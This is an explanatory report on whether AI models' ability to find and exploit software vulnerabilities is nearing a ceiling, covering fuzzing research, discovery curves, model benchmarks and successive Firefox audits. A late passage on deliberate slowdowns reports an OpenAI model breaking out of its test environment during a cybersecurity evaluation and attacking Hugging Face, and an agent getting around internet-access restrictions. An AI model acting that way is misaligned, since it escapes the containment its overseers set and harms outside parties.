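# Whether AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities has a ceiling, and how near current models are to it

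## How software flaws are found, and what a ceiling would look like

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should not allow, such as reading another person's files or taking over the machine. Many services share the same code, so one flaw in a browser, an operating system or a video library exposes everyone who runs that software. For decades people have searched for these mistakes by reading code and running automated tools on it. They now also use large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which have found some flaws that every earlier method missed.

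Whether AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities has a ceiling, and how near current models are to it, is an open question. When Anthropic presented its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they saw no reason to expect a plateau at that point. Taken strictly, this means only that no nearby ceiling is known. Showing that the ceiling is far off would require evidence of how much room remains above current models. The claim that no ceiling exists is false for any single program, because a finite program contains a finite number of mistakes.

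### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability. The maintainers have usually released a fix for it, but the flaw remains on every machine whose owner has not installed the update. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine.

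Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills. A searcher finds a flaw by noticing that the code permits something its programmers did not intend. Exploiting it means using it to achieve something despite mitigations, which are protections that make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. Operating systems, for instance, place their code and data at random locations in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite part of memory does not know what is stored there and needs a second flaw that reveals the layout. This is why some of the exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe combine two, three or four vulnerabilities.

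Models have not learned to find flaws and to exploit them at the same pace. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Both models worked against a test version of the browser without its outer layers of protection, so the figures measure exploit writing and are weak evidence of whether either model could break into a real user's computer. Mythos Preview also sometimes failed to exploit what it found, including a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's machines apart from another's. Models could therefore reach a ceiling at exploiting flaws without reaching one at finding them, so measuring one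 ability does not settle whether the other has a ceiling.

The two skills do overlap, because an exploit also proves that a flaw is real. Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), an essay by the code-security company's founder, notes that this proof removes doubt, since models still report many flaws that do not exist. Memory errors can be confirmed more easily with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it should not. It does not detect logic flaws, in which the code runs normally but does something its specification forbids, such as admitting a user who never gave a password. Automated tools have always had more trouble with logic flaws, and a model's report of one takes more human checking.

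### The discovery curve

A search for flaws consists of many separate attempts, or runs. Anthropic's set-up uses a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks results. To begin a run, the scaffold starts a copy of the program in an environment without internet access and gives the model the source code with a short request to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, runs the program to test the guess, and then either reports a flaw or states that it found nothing. Different runs focus on different files, starting with those the model has already rated most likely, on a scale from 1 to 5, to hold an interesting bug. In a final run on each report, the model checks whether the flaw is real and worth a maintainer's time.

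Two runs on the same code can give different results. Suppose that a single run has probability pᵢ of finding flaw number i. The chance that n independent runs all miss that flaw is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of different flaws after n runs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all the flaws in the program. Drawn against n, this is the discovery curve. It climbs steeply while the easy flaws come in and bends over once only the hard ones remain. A flaw with pᵢ = 0 never turns up, however many runs someone pays for.

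An invented example shows how misleading the bend can be. A program contains 100 flaws. For one searcher, 60 are fairly easy to find, 30 are very hard and 10 are out of reach. A stronger searcher does no better on the 60 easy flaws but has a 2% chance per run of finding each of the other 40.

| Flaws in the program | First searcher: chance per run | Expected finds, 100 runs | Expected finds, 200 runs | Stronger searcher: chance per run | Expected finds, 100 runs |
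|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 0.05 | 59.6 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 0.02 | 26.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 8.7 |
| All 100 | | 62.5 | 65.4 | | 94.3 |

A searcher's results can level off while many flaws remain. The first searcher finds about 62 flaws in 100 runs and only about 3 more in the next 100. More than a third of the program's flaws are still there, though anyone watching the results would conclude that it was nearly clean. Extending the search to 1,000 runs would bring the total to about 79, and no number of runs would bring it past 90. The stronger searcher finds about 94 in its first 100 runs. Even if the maintainers had already repaired everything the first searcher reported in its first 100 runs, the stronger one would still find about 33 flaws.

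The formula treats runs as independent and equally good, whereas Anthropic's scaffold sends them to different files so that they do not report the same bug hundreds of times. The formula also treats the code as fixed, while real projects change every week, losing some bugs and gaining others. Even after accounting for both simplifications, a flat curve does not show that the code is free of bugs.

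### Four kinds of limit

The word "ceiling" covers at least four things, which call for different evidence.

A flat curve can mean that the search has reached either the supply limit, which is the number of vulnerabilities in the software (100 in the example), or the skill limit, which is the number the searcher can recognise (90 for the first searcher above). Having a different and preferably stronger searcher examine the same code helps show which limit applies. If the new searcher finds more flaws, the first had reached a skill limit. If several able searchers with different methods and ample budgets all find the same few flaws, or none, the supply limit becomes the better explanation. The overlap between their finds can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain.

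The searchers have to differ, however. An April 2026 essay from Semgrep raises the possibility that language models search in similar places, as human researchers do, who tend to look where searching is easiest. If two models had the same blind spot, their results would agree and both would miss the same flaws. The essay leaves open how much the models overlap.

The cost limit is the point at which the next vulnerability costs more to find than it is worth. If a run in the example costs $20, the first searcher begins by paying about $7 per flaw. After 100 runs the next flaw costs about $450, and after 200 runs about $810. Searchers can recognize a cost limit because they start finding flaws again when someone multiplies the budget or the price of a run falls. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* sets out the calculation for fuzzing, an automated method. It compares the cost of machines,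 electricity and the people who sort and repair the bugs with the average cost of responding to a vulnerability that fuzzing could have prevented. The limit depends on the target. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, from a company that sells vulnerability discovery, mentions a price of $9 million for a set of exploits against Apple's iOS, and at such prices a buyer will keep searching long after the maintainer of a small library has stopped.

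The test limit is the highest ability that a test can measure, and a model's real ability may be higher. When several models score close to full marks, their scores no longer show which is better, and a chart of the scores flattens even though the models keep improving. A gap between models that disappears on one test and reappears on a harder one is a sign of this limit. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had largely outgrown the benchmarks that Anthropic used before. They turned to zero-days in real software partly for that reason and partly because a model can do well on old vulnerabilities by remembering them. In a few cases, the model referred to published walkthroughs of the flaws it was supposed to exploit. A search for zero-days has no maximum score, but the total number of flaws is unknown, so forty new ones may be nearly all that a program contains or a small part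 of it.

### Fuzzing, a method that levelled off

The history of fuzzing shows these limits in practice. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. It needs little understanding of the program and runs on an enormous scale. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reported that OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. By 2020, Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines for over three years and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects. Because maintainers fix the bugs that fuzzers report, the same machines find fewer and fewer new ones.

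Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much computing it takes to keep finding new flaws. They collected more than four CPU years of data (one CPU year is one processor working for a year) from almost 300 open-source programs. Of these, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz and 25 from a Google test set in which every program has at least one known vulnerability. The other six were widely used programs such as the network tool Wireshark and the video library FFmpeg. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, and recorded vulnerabilities, crashes and how much of the code the inputs reached.

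With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities in the test set fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. Extra machines helped much less in finding additional flaws in a fixed time, because each doubling of the machines added only a roughly constant number. A straight line fitted to the number of vulnerabilities found against the number of doublings explained more than 97% of the variation. Böhme and Falk call this an exponential cost. In their hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding bugs, so it runs 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 100 times Google's increased number of machines to find at most five more in a month.

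The discovery curve explains the pattern. As the number of machines doubles repeatedly, the chance of finding one particular flaw stays close to zero for a long time, rises to nearly one over a few doublings, and stays there. If the flaws differ enormously in difficulty, each doubling makes only the next small group likely to be found. In one simulation, Böhme and Falk spread the probabilities of 1,000 flaws evenly over 32 successive halvings. Each doubling of effort should then yield about 1,000/32, or 31, further flaws, and the simulated curve is close to a straight line with about that slope.

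The data have limits. Böhme and Falk simulated the larger fleets by rescaling the clock on recorded campaigns, as if more machines had generated the same inputs faster with no coordination overhead, so their estimate of the resources needed is, if anything, too low. The vulnerability counts come from the 25 programs in the test set, which yielded fewer than ten additional vulnerabilities. The law also assumes that flaws vary widely in how hard they are to find, and it would fail if they were all equally hard.

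Most importantly, the result holds only if the fuzzer stays the same. Several practitioners made this point when commenting on the paper, including Cornelius Aschermann, who thought that better ways of altering inputs and using feedback could reduce the effort needed by orders of magnitude. In the worked example, raising the chance of finding each of the 30 very hard flaws from 0.001 to 0.02 per run helps about as much as doing 20 times as many runs. For the 10 flaws that the first searcher cannot find at all, no number of runs can substitute for greater skill. The law therefore describes a method of fixed skill, whereas skill changes from one generation of language models to the next.

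#### Estimating what the next input will find

When a fuzzer has found nothing for a week, the team running it wants to know how strong this is as evidence that no flaws remain. Böhme took the answer from ecology, where a biologist who has caught a thousand insects in a rain forest wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. In his framework, an input corresponds to an insect, and its species is whatever the tester cares about, such as the path the input takes through the program or the memory error it exposes.

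The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next observation is a new species at f₁/n, where n is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. The more species have been seen only once, the more are probably still unseen. Böhme tested estimators of this kind on six security-critical programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that their bias was reasonably low, even though the fuzzer AFL steers its inputs towards new behaviour and so does not sample at random.

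The method also helps interpret a search that finds no errors. In that case, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a roadmap for this line of research, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. An error would count as something new, so finding one cannot be more likely than finding anything new at all. A client could ask for a bound of, say, one in 100 million, and the tester could work out how much more fuzzing that would take.

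In the invented program above, the first searcher will have seen between four and five flaws exactly once after 100 runs. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore about 0.046 new flaws in the next run, close to the true figure of 0.045. But the ten flaws that this searcher cannot find do not appear in the data. Böhme states explicitly that the inference covers what lies within the fuzzer's search space. The estimate can show that a given searcher is close to the end of what it will find, but not what a different searcher would find in the same code.

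Semgrep's founder writes that fuzzing's yield fell off much faster than expected and thinks that language models' yield will too, as with every new technique. The founder also holds that most programs are nowhere near free of vulnerabilities. AISLE instead stresses that fuzzing has not exhausted the flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where a decade of continuous automated analysis has kept producing findings. These observations about fuzzing are compatible, because a method's yield can shrink severely without reaching zero. Both companies sell security tools and gain if customers believe that many flaws remain.

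### A flaw that the fuzzers left behind

FFmpeg is a library that encodes and decodes video, and nearly every major service that handles video depends on it. Researchers have fuzzed it for years, and some have written papers on how best to fuzz media libraries. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most popular video formats it supports.

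H.264 allows a frame to consist of several slices. The decoder numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, with one number reserved for parts not yet assigned to a slice. The slice counter can go higher than the table can store. If a frame contains 65,536 slices, one of them receives the reserved number, and the decoder treats an empty position as a real neighbour. It then writes a few bytes outside its allocated memory and crashes. The underlying convention dates from 2003 but was harmless until a 2010 rewrite made it a vulnerability.

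The fuzzers probably missed the flaw because real video uses only a handful of slices per frame. Random changes to video files will hardly ever produce a frame with tens of thousands of slices, and without such a frame nothing crashes. Someone reading the code can see the mismatch between the counter and the table even if no video has ever triggered it. In terms of the discovery curve, pᵢ was close to zero for a fuzzer and a good deal higher for the model. It is hard to say how much higher, because Anthropic's account does not give the number of runs that found this flaw. The company's several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also found several other important vulnerabilities.

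The flaw had been in the code for about ten years when Böhme and Falk ran AFL on FFmpeg ten times, for 96 hours each. They were measuring how much code the inputs reached, not testing whether AFL would find the flaw, but their study is a fair example of the kind of search that missed it.

Carlini and colleagues do not rate the flaw as critical and think that anyone would find it hard to turn into a working exploit. They are also describing their own company's model. They say that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw, but this can only mean that nobody had reported it, since someone who found it and wanted to use it would have kept quiet. With those reservations, the case closely matches the invented example. Fuzzing had reached a limit of skill, or at best of cost, while at least one flaw remained. Only a different searcher could reveal whether Mythos Preview has also missed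 flaws in FFmpeg.

### The models and their dates

Results in this field go out of date within months, so it matters which model produced them and when. Seven models come up repeatedly, two from Anthropic and five from OpenAI. Most are general-purpose systems that are also good at security work. The exception is GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them and help fix them. OpenAI released it to a small group of vetted customers and rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity under its own safety framework, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

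GPT-6.2 Astra is the most recent of the seven, but other models came out the same month. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, a day after GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only verified organisations and some business customers can use it. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5 on an internal test of rediscovering known flaws, a kind of test in which memory can help. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company has delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, for its next generation from November 2026 to January 2027 in order to strengthen safety measures.

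| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February | Generally available; much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | General-purpose; open only to selected partners and open-source developers |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | First half of the year | General-purpose; older than GPT-5.6 Sol |
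| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Mid-year | General-purpose; older than GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September | General-purpose flagship; the basis of GPT-6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 5 November | Specialised in security work; open only to vetted customers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | General-purpose flagship, successor to GPT-6 Astra |

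## The argument made for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Carlini and colleagues published their technical account of it the same day. They saw "no reason to think" that language models' cybersecurity abilities would plateau with Mythos Preview. They expected models from Anthropic and other developers to keep improving at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities over the coming months and years, and advised readers to prepare on that assumption.

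This adds a prediction to the weaker claim that no nearby ceiling is known. A successor no better at security work would count against the prediction. Later models have so far been consistent with it. One of them, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

The argument has three premises:

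- Within months, models had gone from finding only trivial flaws to writing working exploits.
- The improvement followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, without training aimed at security.
- Those general gains will continue.

Carlini and colleagues measure the improvement and comment briefly on its cause, but offer no separate evidence that general progress will continue.

### From trivial flaws to working exploits

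They write that a few months before April, models could exploit only fairly unsophisticated vulnerabilities, and a few months before that, they could not identify any nontrivial ones. They give no dates or model names for these stages, but they do report results from tests of Anthropic's own models. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never wrote an exploit without human help. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw that would let them run code on someone else's machine, left it working overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning.

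The most systematic comparison is a test that Anthropic regularly runs on its models, using about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where a tester can feed data into the projects' code. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can produce on a five-step severity scale, from a basic crash (step 1) to full control over which instructions the program executes next (step 5).

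Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached step 1 between 150 and 175 times and step 2 about 100 times, but step 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at steps 1 and 2 and a few at steps 3 and 4. It reached step 5 on ten fully patched targets, so it could not have relied on a flaw the maintainers had already fixed.

Crashes at the two lowest steps rose from about 4% of entry points to 8.5%, while complete takeovers rose from none to ten. Every model gets the same number of runs, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference. Extra spending might, because Anthropic does not give the cost of a run for each model. Ten takeovers in 7,000 runs is a small share, but nobody knows how many of the entry points contain a flaw serious enough to allow one, so the test does not show how much room for improvement remains.

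Anthropic sells access to its models and chose which results to publish. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie make this objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, and compare the published successes to a "highlight reel". Anthropic did not say how often Mythos Preview had wrongly reported a flaw. It reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but those reports had already been filtered, so the figure is weak evidence about the unfiltered output. Schneier and Lie add that independent researchers studying similar models found that a model that detects nearly every real bug may also report plausible flaws in correct code.

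The objection has some merit, especially for logic flaws, which are harder to confirm than memory errors. Carlini and colleagues also could not describe most of their findings, because maintainers had fixed less than 1% of them. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld reports, so that once Anthropic releases those reports, anyone can verify that it had them in April. The fingerprints cannot show whether the published examples were typical.

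Schneier and Lie also expect Mythos Preview to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. If they are right, models could reach a limit in those fields while still improving on browsers and operating systems. But an attacker who knew the field could supply some of the missing knowledge, so a person using the model might get past the limit it reaches alone.

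Anthropic still has a commercial interest, so outside evidence matters more than the company's own description of its progress. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic presented Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering in November, shortly before its expected stock-market debut.

### How large the jump was

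In June, Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It reached separate conclusions about exploiting flaws and finding them.

To measure how well models exploit vulnerabilities, Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached its score around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits.

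Some commentators had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Epoch gives two explanations. Several evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. Many of the first comparisons also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap became visible on newer tests that left more room for scores to differ, such as ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser.

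Epoch's index also has weaknesses. Many scores come from developers' own documents, and the tests allow different numbers of attempts. Much of the jump comes from four tests, one of which Anthropic designed. For ExploitGym, a set of 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, Epoch had to assume how many a perfect model could exploit. It chose 65% and found that any assumption of 50% or more gave similar results. The wide interval is a better guide than the single figure of seven months.

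The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because models already scored at or near the maximum on every public test of that skill. Epoch instead counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The monthly figure was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to the partners who used Mythos Preview on their software, and OpenAI was running its own programme. The increase could therefore come from better models, more searching or both.

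Older models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though AISLE had given them the relevant pieces of code, which makes the task much easier. When Semgrep gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files and asked them only to look for vulnerabilities, neither found either of the two flaws in the experiment.

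Epoch also cites curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, in which Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The five-step test does suggest some improvement in finding, since crashes more than doubled over the same number of runs. However, a model must both notice a flaw and work out how to trigger it, so the test doesn't measure finding alone. The evidence for a rapid rise is strong for exploiting vulnerabilities but only moderate for finding them.

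### General progress as the cause

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to better coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also make the model better at fixing vulnerabilities. If they are right, anyone who builds a better general-purpose model will also make it better at finding vulnerabilities, even without planning to. That ability would then level off only if general progress stopped or no longer helped with security.

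Outsiders cannot inspect the training, and the word "explicitly" leaves open how much bug-hunting was part of ordinary programming practice. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, offers indirect support for the idea that security ability follows general ability. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview at carrying out a simulated attack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Two companies would be likely to reach similar levels at about the same time if the idea is right, but they could also have done so by training on similar security tasks.

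If Mythos Preview had no special training for security work, its developers could still have improved it by adding some. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber this way, so progress in security could continue even if general progress in AI slowed.

Epoch AI tracks general gains with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The highest score has risen at a roughly constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

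| Model with the highest score at its release | Release date | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed point of the scale |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

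The top score rose by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year. There was no sign of slowing by June 2026, but a plateau could last several months before it was clear in the index. The trend adds only a little over one point a month, and a new model's score is uncertain by about three points in either direction.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will do a whole job well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that led the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The index is better evidence that models are improving than of what they can do in practice.

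General progress also does not translate into security ability at a constant rate. The general index rose steadily through the spring of 2026, while Mythos Preview scored well above the trend on Epoch's security index. One possible reason is that an exploit requires many steps in a row to succeed. In a hypothetical exploit with 20 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and later gains can look like a slowdown because the success rate is already high.

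### What "no reason to think" supports

If a trend has continued for some time and its apparent cause is still at work, it is reasonable to expect the next model to be better. Carlini and colleagues' evidence supports that expectation, and maintainers can plan on a better model. The evidence does not show that the ceiling is far away, because it might look the same if the ceiling were near.

An S-shaped growth curve makes the difficulty precise. Suppose that ability A at time t follows

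A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k is the speed of growth and t₀ is the date on which ability reaches half of L. Well before t₀, the curve is almost the same as L·e^(k(t − t₀)). If the ceiling were twice as high and the halfway date came later by (ln 2)/k, this early part would not change at all. Someone who had only the early data could not tell the two ceilings apart. Growth is fastest at the halfway point, so a steep rise shows that ability has not yet levelled off but says little about how much remains.

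Failing to see a reason for a plateau is informative only if an approaching plateau would have left visible signs. There are several to look for:

- Successive models gain less on tests that still have room at the top.
- Several strong models search the same code and mostly report the same flaws.
- Much larger budgets yield few new finds even for the newest model.
- General ability keeps rising while security ability stays flat.

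Anthropic could see only some of these signs in April, because Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on most of the company's older tests. Carlini and colleagues also published no discovery curve for the model. On the tests where higher scores were still possible, including the five-step test, Mythos Preview showed large gains over Opus 4.6.

In June, Anthropic reported a smaller gain for its next model, Mythos 5. On a version of the OSS-Fuzz test, it triggered a crash 80% of the time, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. The models were released only two months apart, and some of the targets may contain no flaw that would cause a crash, so the small gain could reflect the short interval or the test's limits as easily as slower progress in skill.

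A full benchmark score can be mistaken for a ceiling, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Part of the difference may come from memory of the older vulnerabilities. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

Models learn much of what they know from human writing, but their ability to find vulnerabilities may not stop at the level of the best human experts. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new class of vulnerability. Human experts are limited by time, memory and patience, while Carlini and colleagues credit models with encyclopaedic knowledge of earlier bugs and more thoroughness than any person can manage. There are also flaws left to find that have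 survived decades of expert review, such as the 27-year-old one that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD.

Training need not stop at the human level either, because a developer can check automatically whether an attempt caused a crash or a successful takeover of the target system, and can therefore reward a model for results that no person has demonstrated. This removes one reason to expect models to stop at the level of the best experts, but it doesn't show how far beyond that level they will get.

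### Possible reasons for a slowdown

Carlini and colleagues write that "there are only so many classes of vulnerabilities" to explain why models do so well, and they note that most human researchers also reuse known classes and techniques. The point could also suggest a limit, because a model that knows every class has no more classes to learn.

A model that knows a class of flaw may still miss examples of it. The signs of an error may be spread over thousands of lines of code, and spotting them may take better reasoning. Attackers can also combine flaws. A program with 20 minor flaws contains 1,140 possible groups of three, and although most would be useless to an attacker, a few might allow a serious attack. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which tested Mythos Preview on their own software, reported that it could combine low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits. Current models may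 therefore still be far from recognising every example, even though the number of classes limits how many kinds of flaw there are to learn.

The least supported premise in Anthropic's account is that general AI progress will not slow, and some forecasters expect that it will. The pace has changed before. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its general index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If developers exhaust the gains from these methods and find no replacement, progress could return to the earlier pace. Models would then improve about half as fast as they have recently, but they would not have reached a ceiling.

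AI's contribution to its own development might instead help sustain the trend by speeding up research. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But if each further improvement takes more research than the last, doubling the speed of research will not double the speed of progress.

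Developers can also slow progress deliberately. In July 2026, news emerged that an OpenAI model had broken out of its isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Partly in response, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1*. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September, it said it was pausing training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

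These pauses did not stop developers from releasing stronger models. TecAdmin lists eight releases between 9 and 18 November, including new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But much of the work on those models may have been done before the pauses, so the full effect may come later. Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training of its next generation from November to January could push back stronger models in 2027. At 14 points a year, a two-month delay across the whole industry would set models back a little over 2 points on Epoch's general index, unless developers made up the lost time.

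A pause and a ceiling would both appear as a flat line in the scores of released models. Once training resumed, progress should pick up again after a pause, but further training would bring little at a ceiling. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has suggested one measure that might help to tell them apart. OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. If developers published this figure for unreleased models, outsiders could see whether general progress was continuing during a pause. They would still need security tests to know whether the ability to find and exploit flaws was also rising.

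## Firefox: one browser searched by successive models

In 2026 three AI models in turn searched the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities, and each reported high-severity flaws that earlier searches had missed. Firefox is a demanding target because its source code is public, and Mozilla's engineers and outside researchers have fuzzed and reviewed it for decades. Comparing the models on one program also keeps the target roughly constant.

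### Three batches of flaws

Anthropic's researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox for two weeks in January, starting with the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Finds 22 Firefox Vulnerabilities Using Claude Opus 4.6 AI Model* (2026) that the search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files. Mozilla counted 22 vulnerabilities from this work, 14 of them high-severity, and fixed them in Firefox 148 (*Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*). Anthropic also reported 90 other bugs, including kinds of logic error that fuzzers had not uncovered. The 14 high-severity flaws equalled almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox during 2025, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

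Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing system and ran many copies of a model, each on one file. It began with Opus 4.6 and later switched to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gave their severities.

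A batch of 81 high-severity flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. OpenAI sent Mozilla reproducible tests and proposed patches. OpenAI also identified 30 known Firefox issues that were more severe than previously reported, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

| Model | Who searched | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
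| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, January | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Mozilla, spring | 180 | 80 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI, reported in November | 81 | Not reported | Not reported |

Mozilla rates a flaw high if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A moderate flaw would otherwise be rated high, but triggering it requires unusual and complex steps from the victim. A low flaw is far from causing harm.

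The figure of 81 comes from OpenAI. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that GPT-6 Cyber had found previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities and helped Mozilla ship fixes, but he gave no number. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) repeats another outlet's report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security advisory for Firefox 159, but Bot Mutiny had not checked the advisory.

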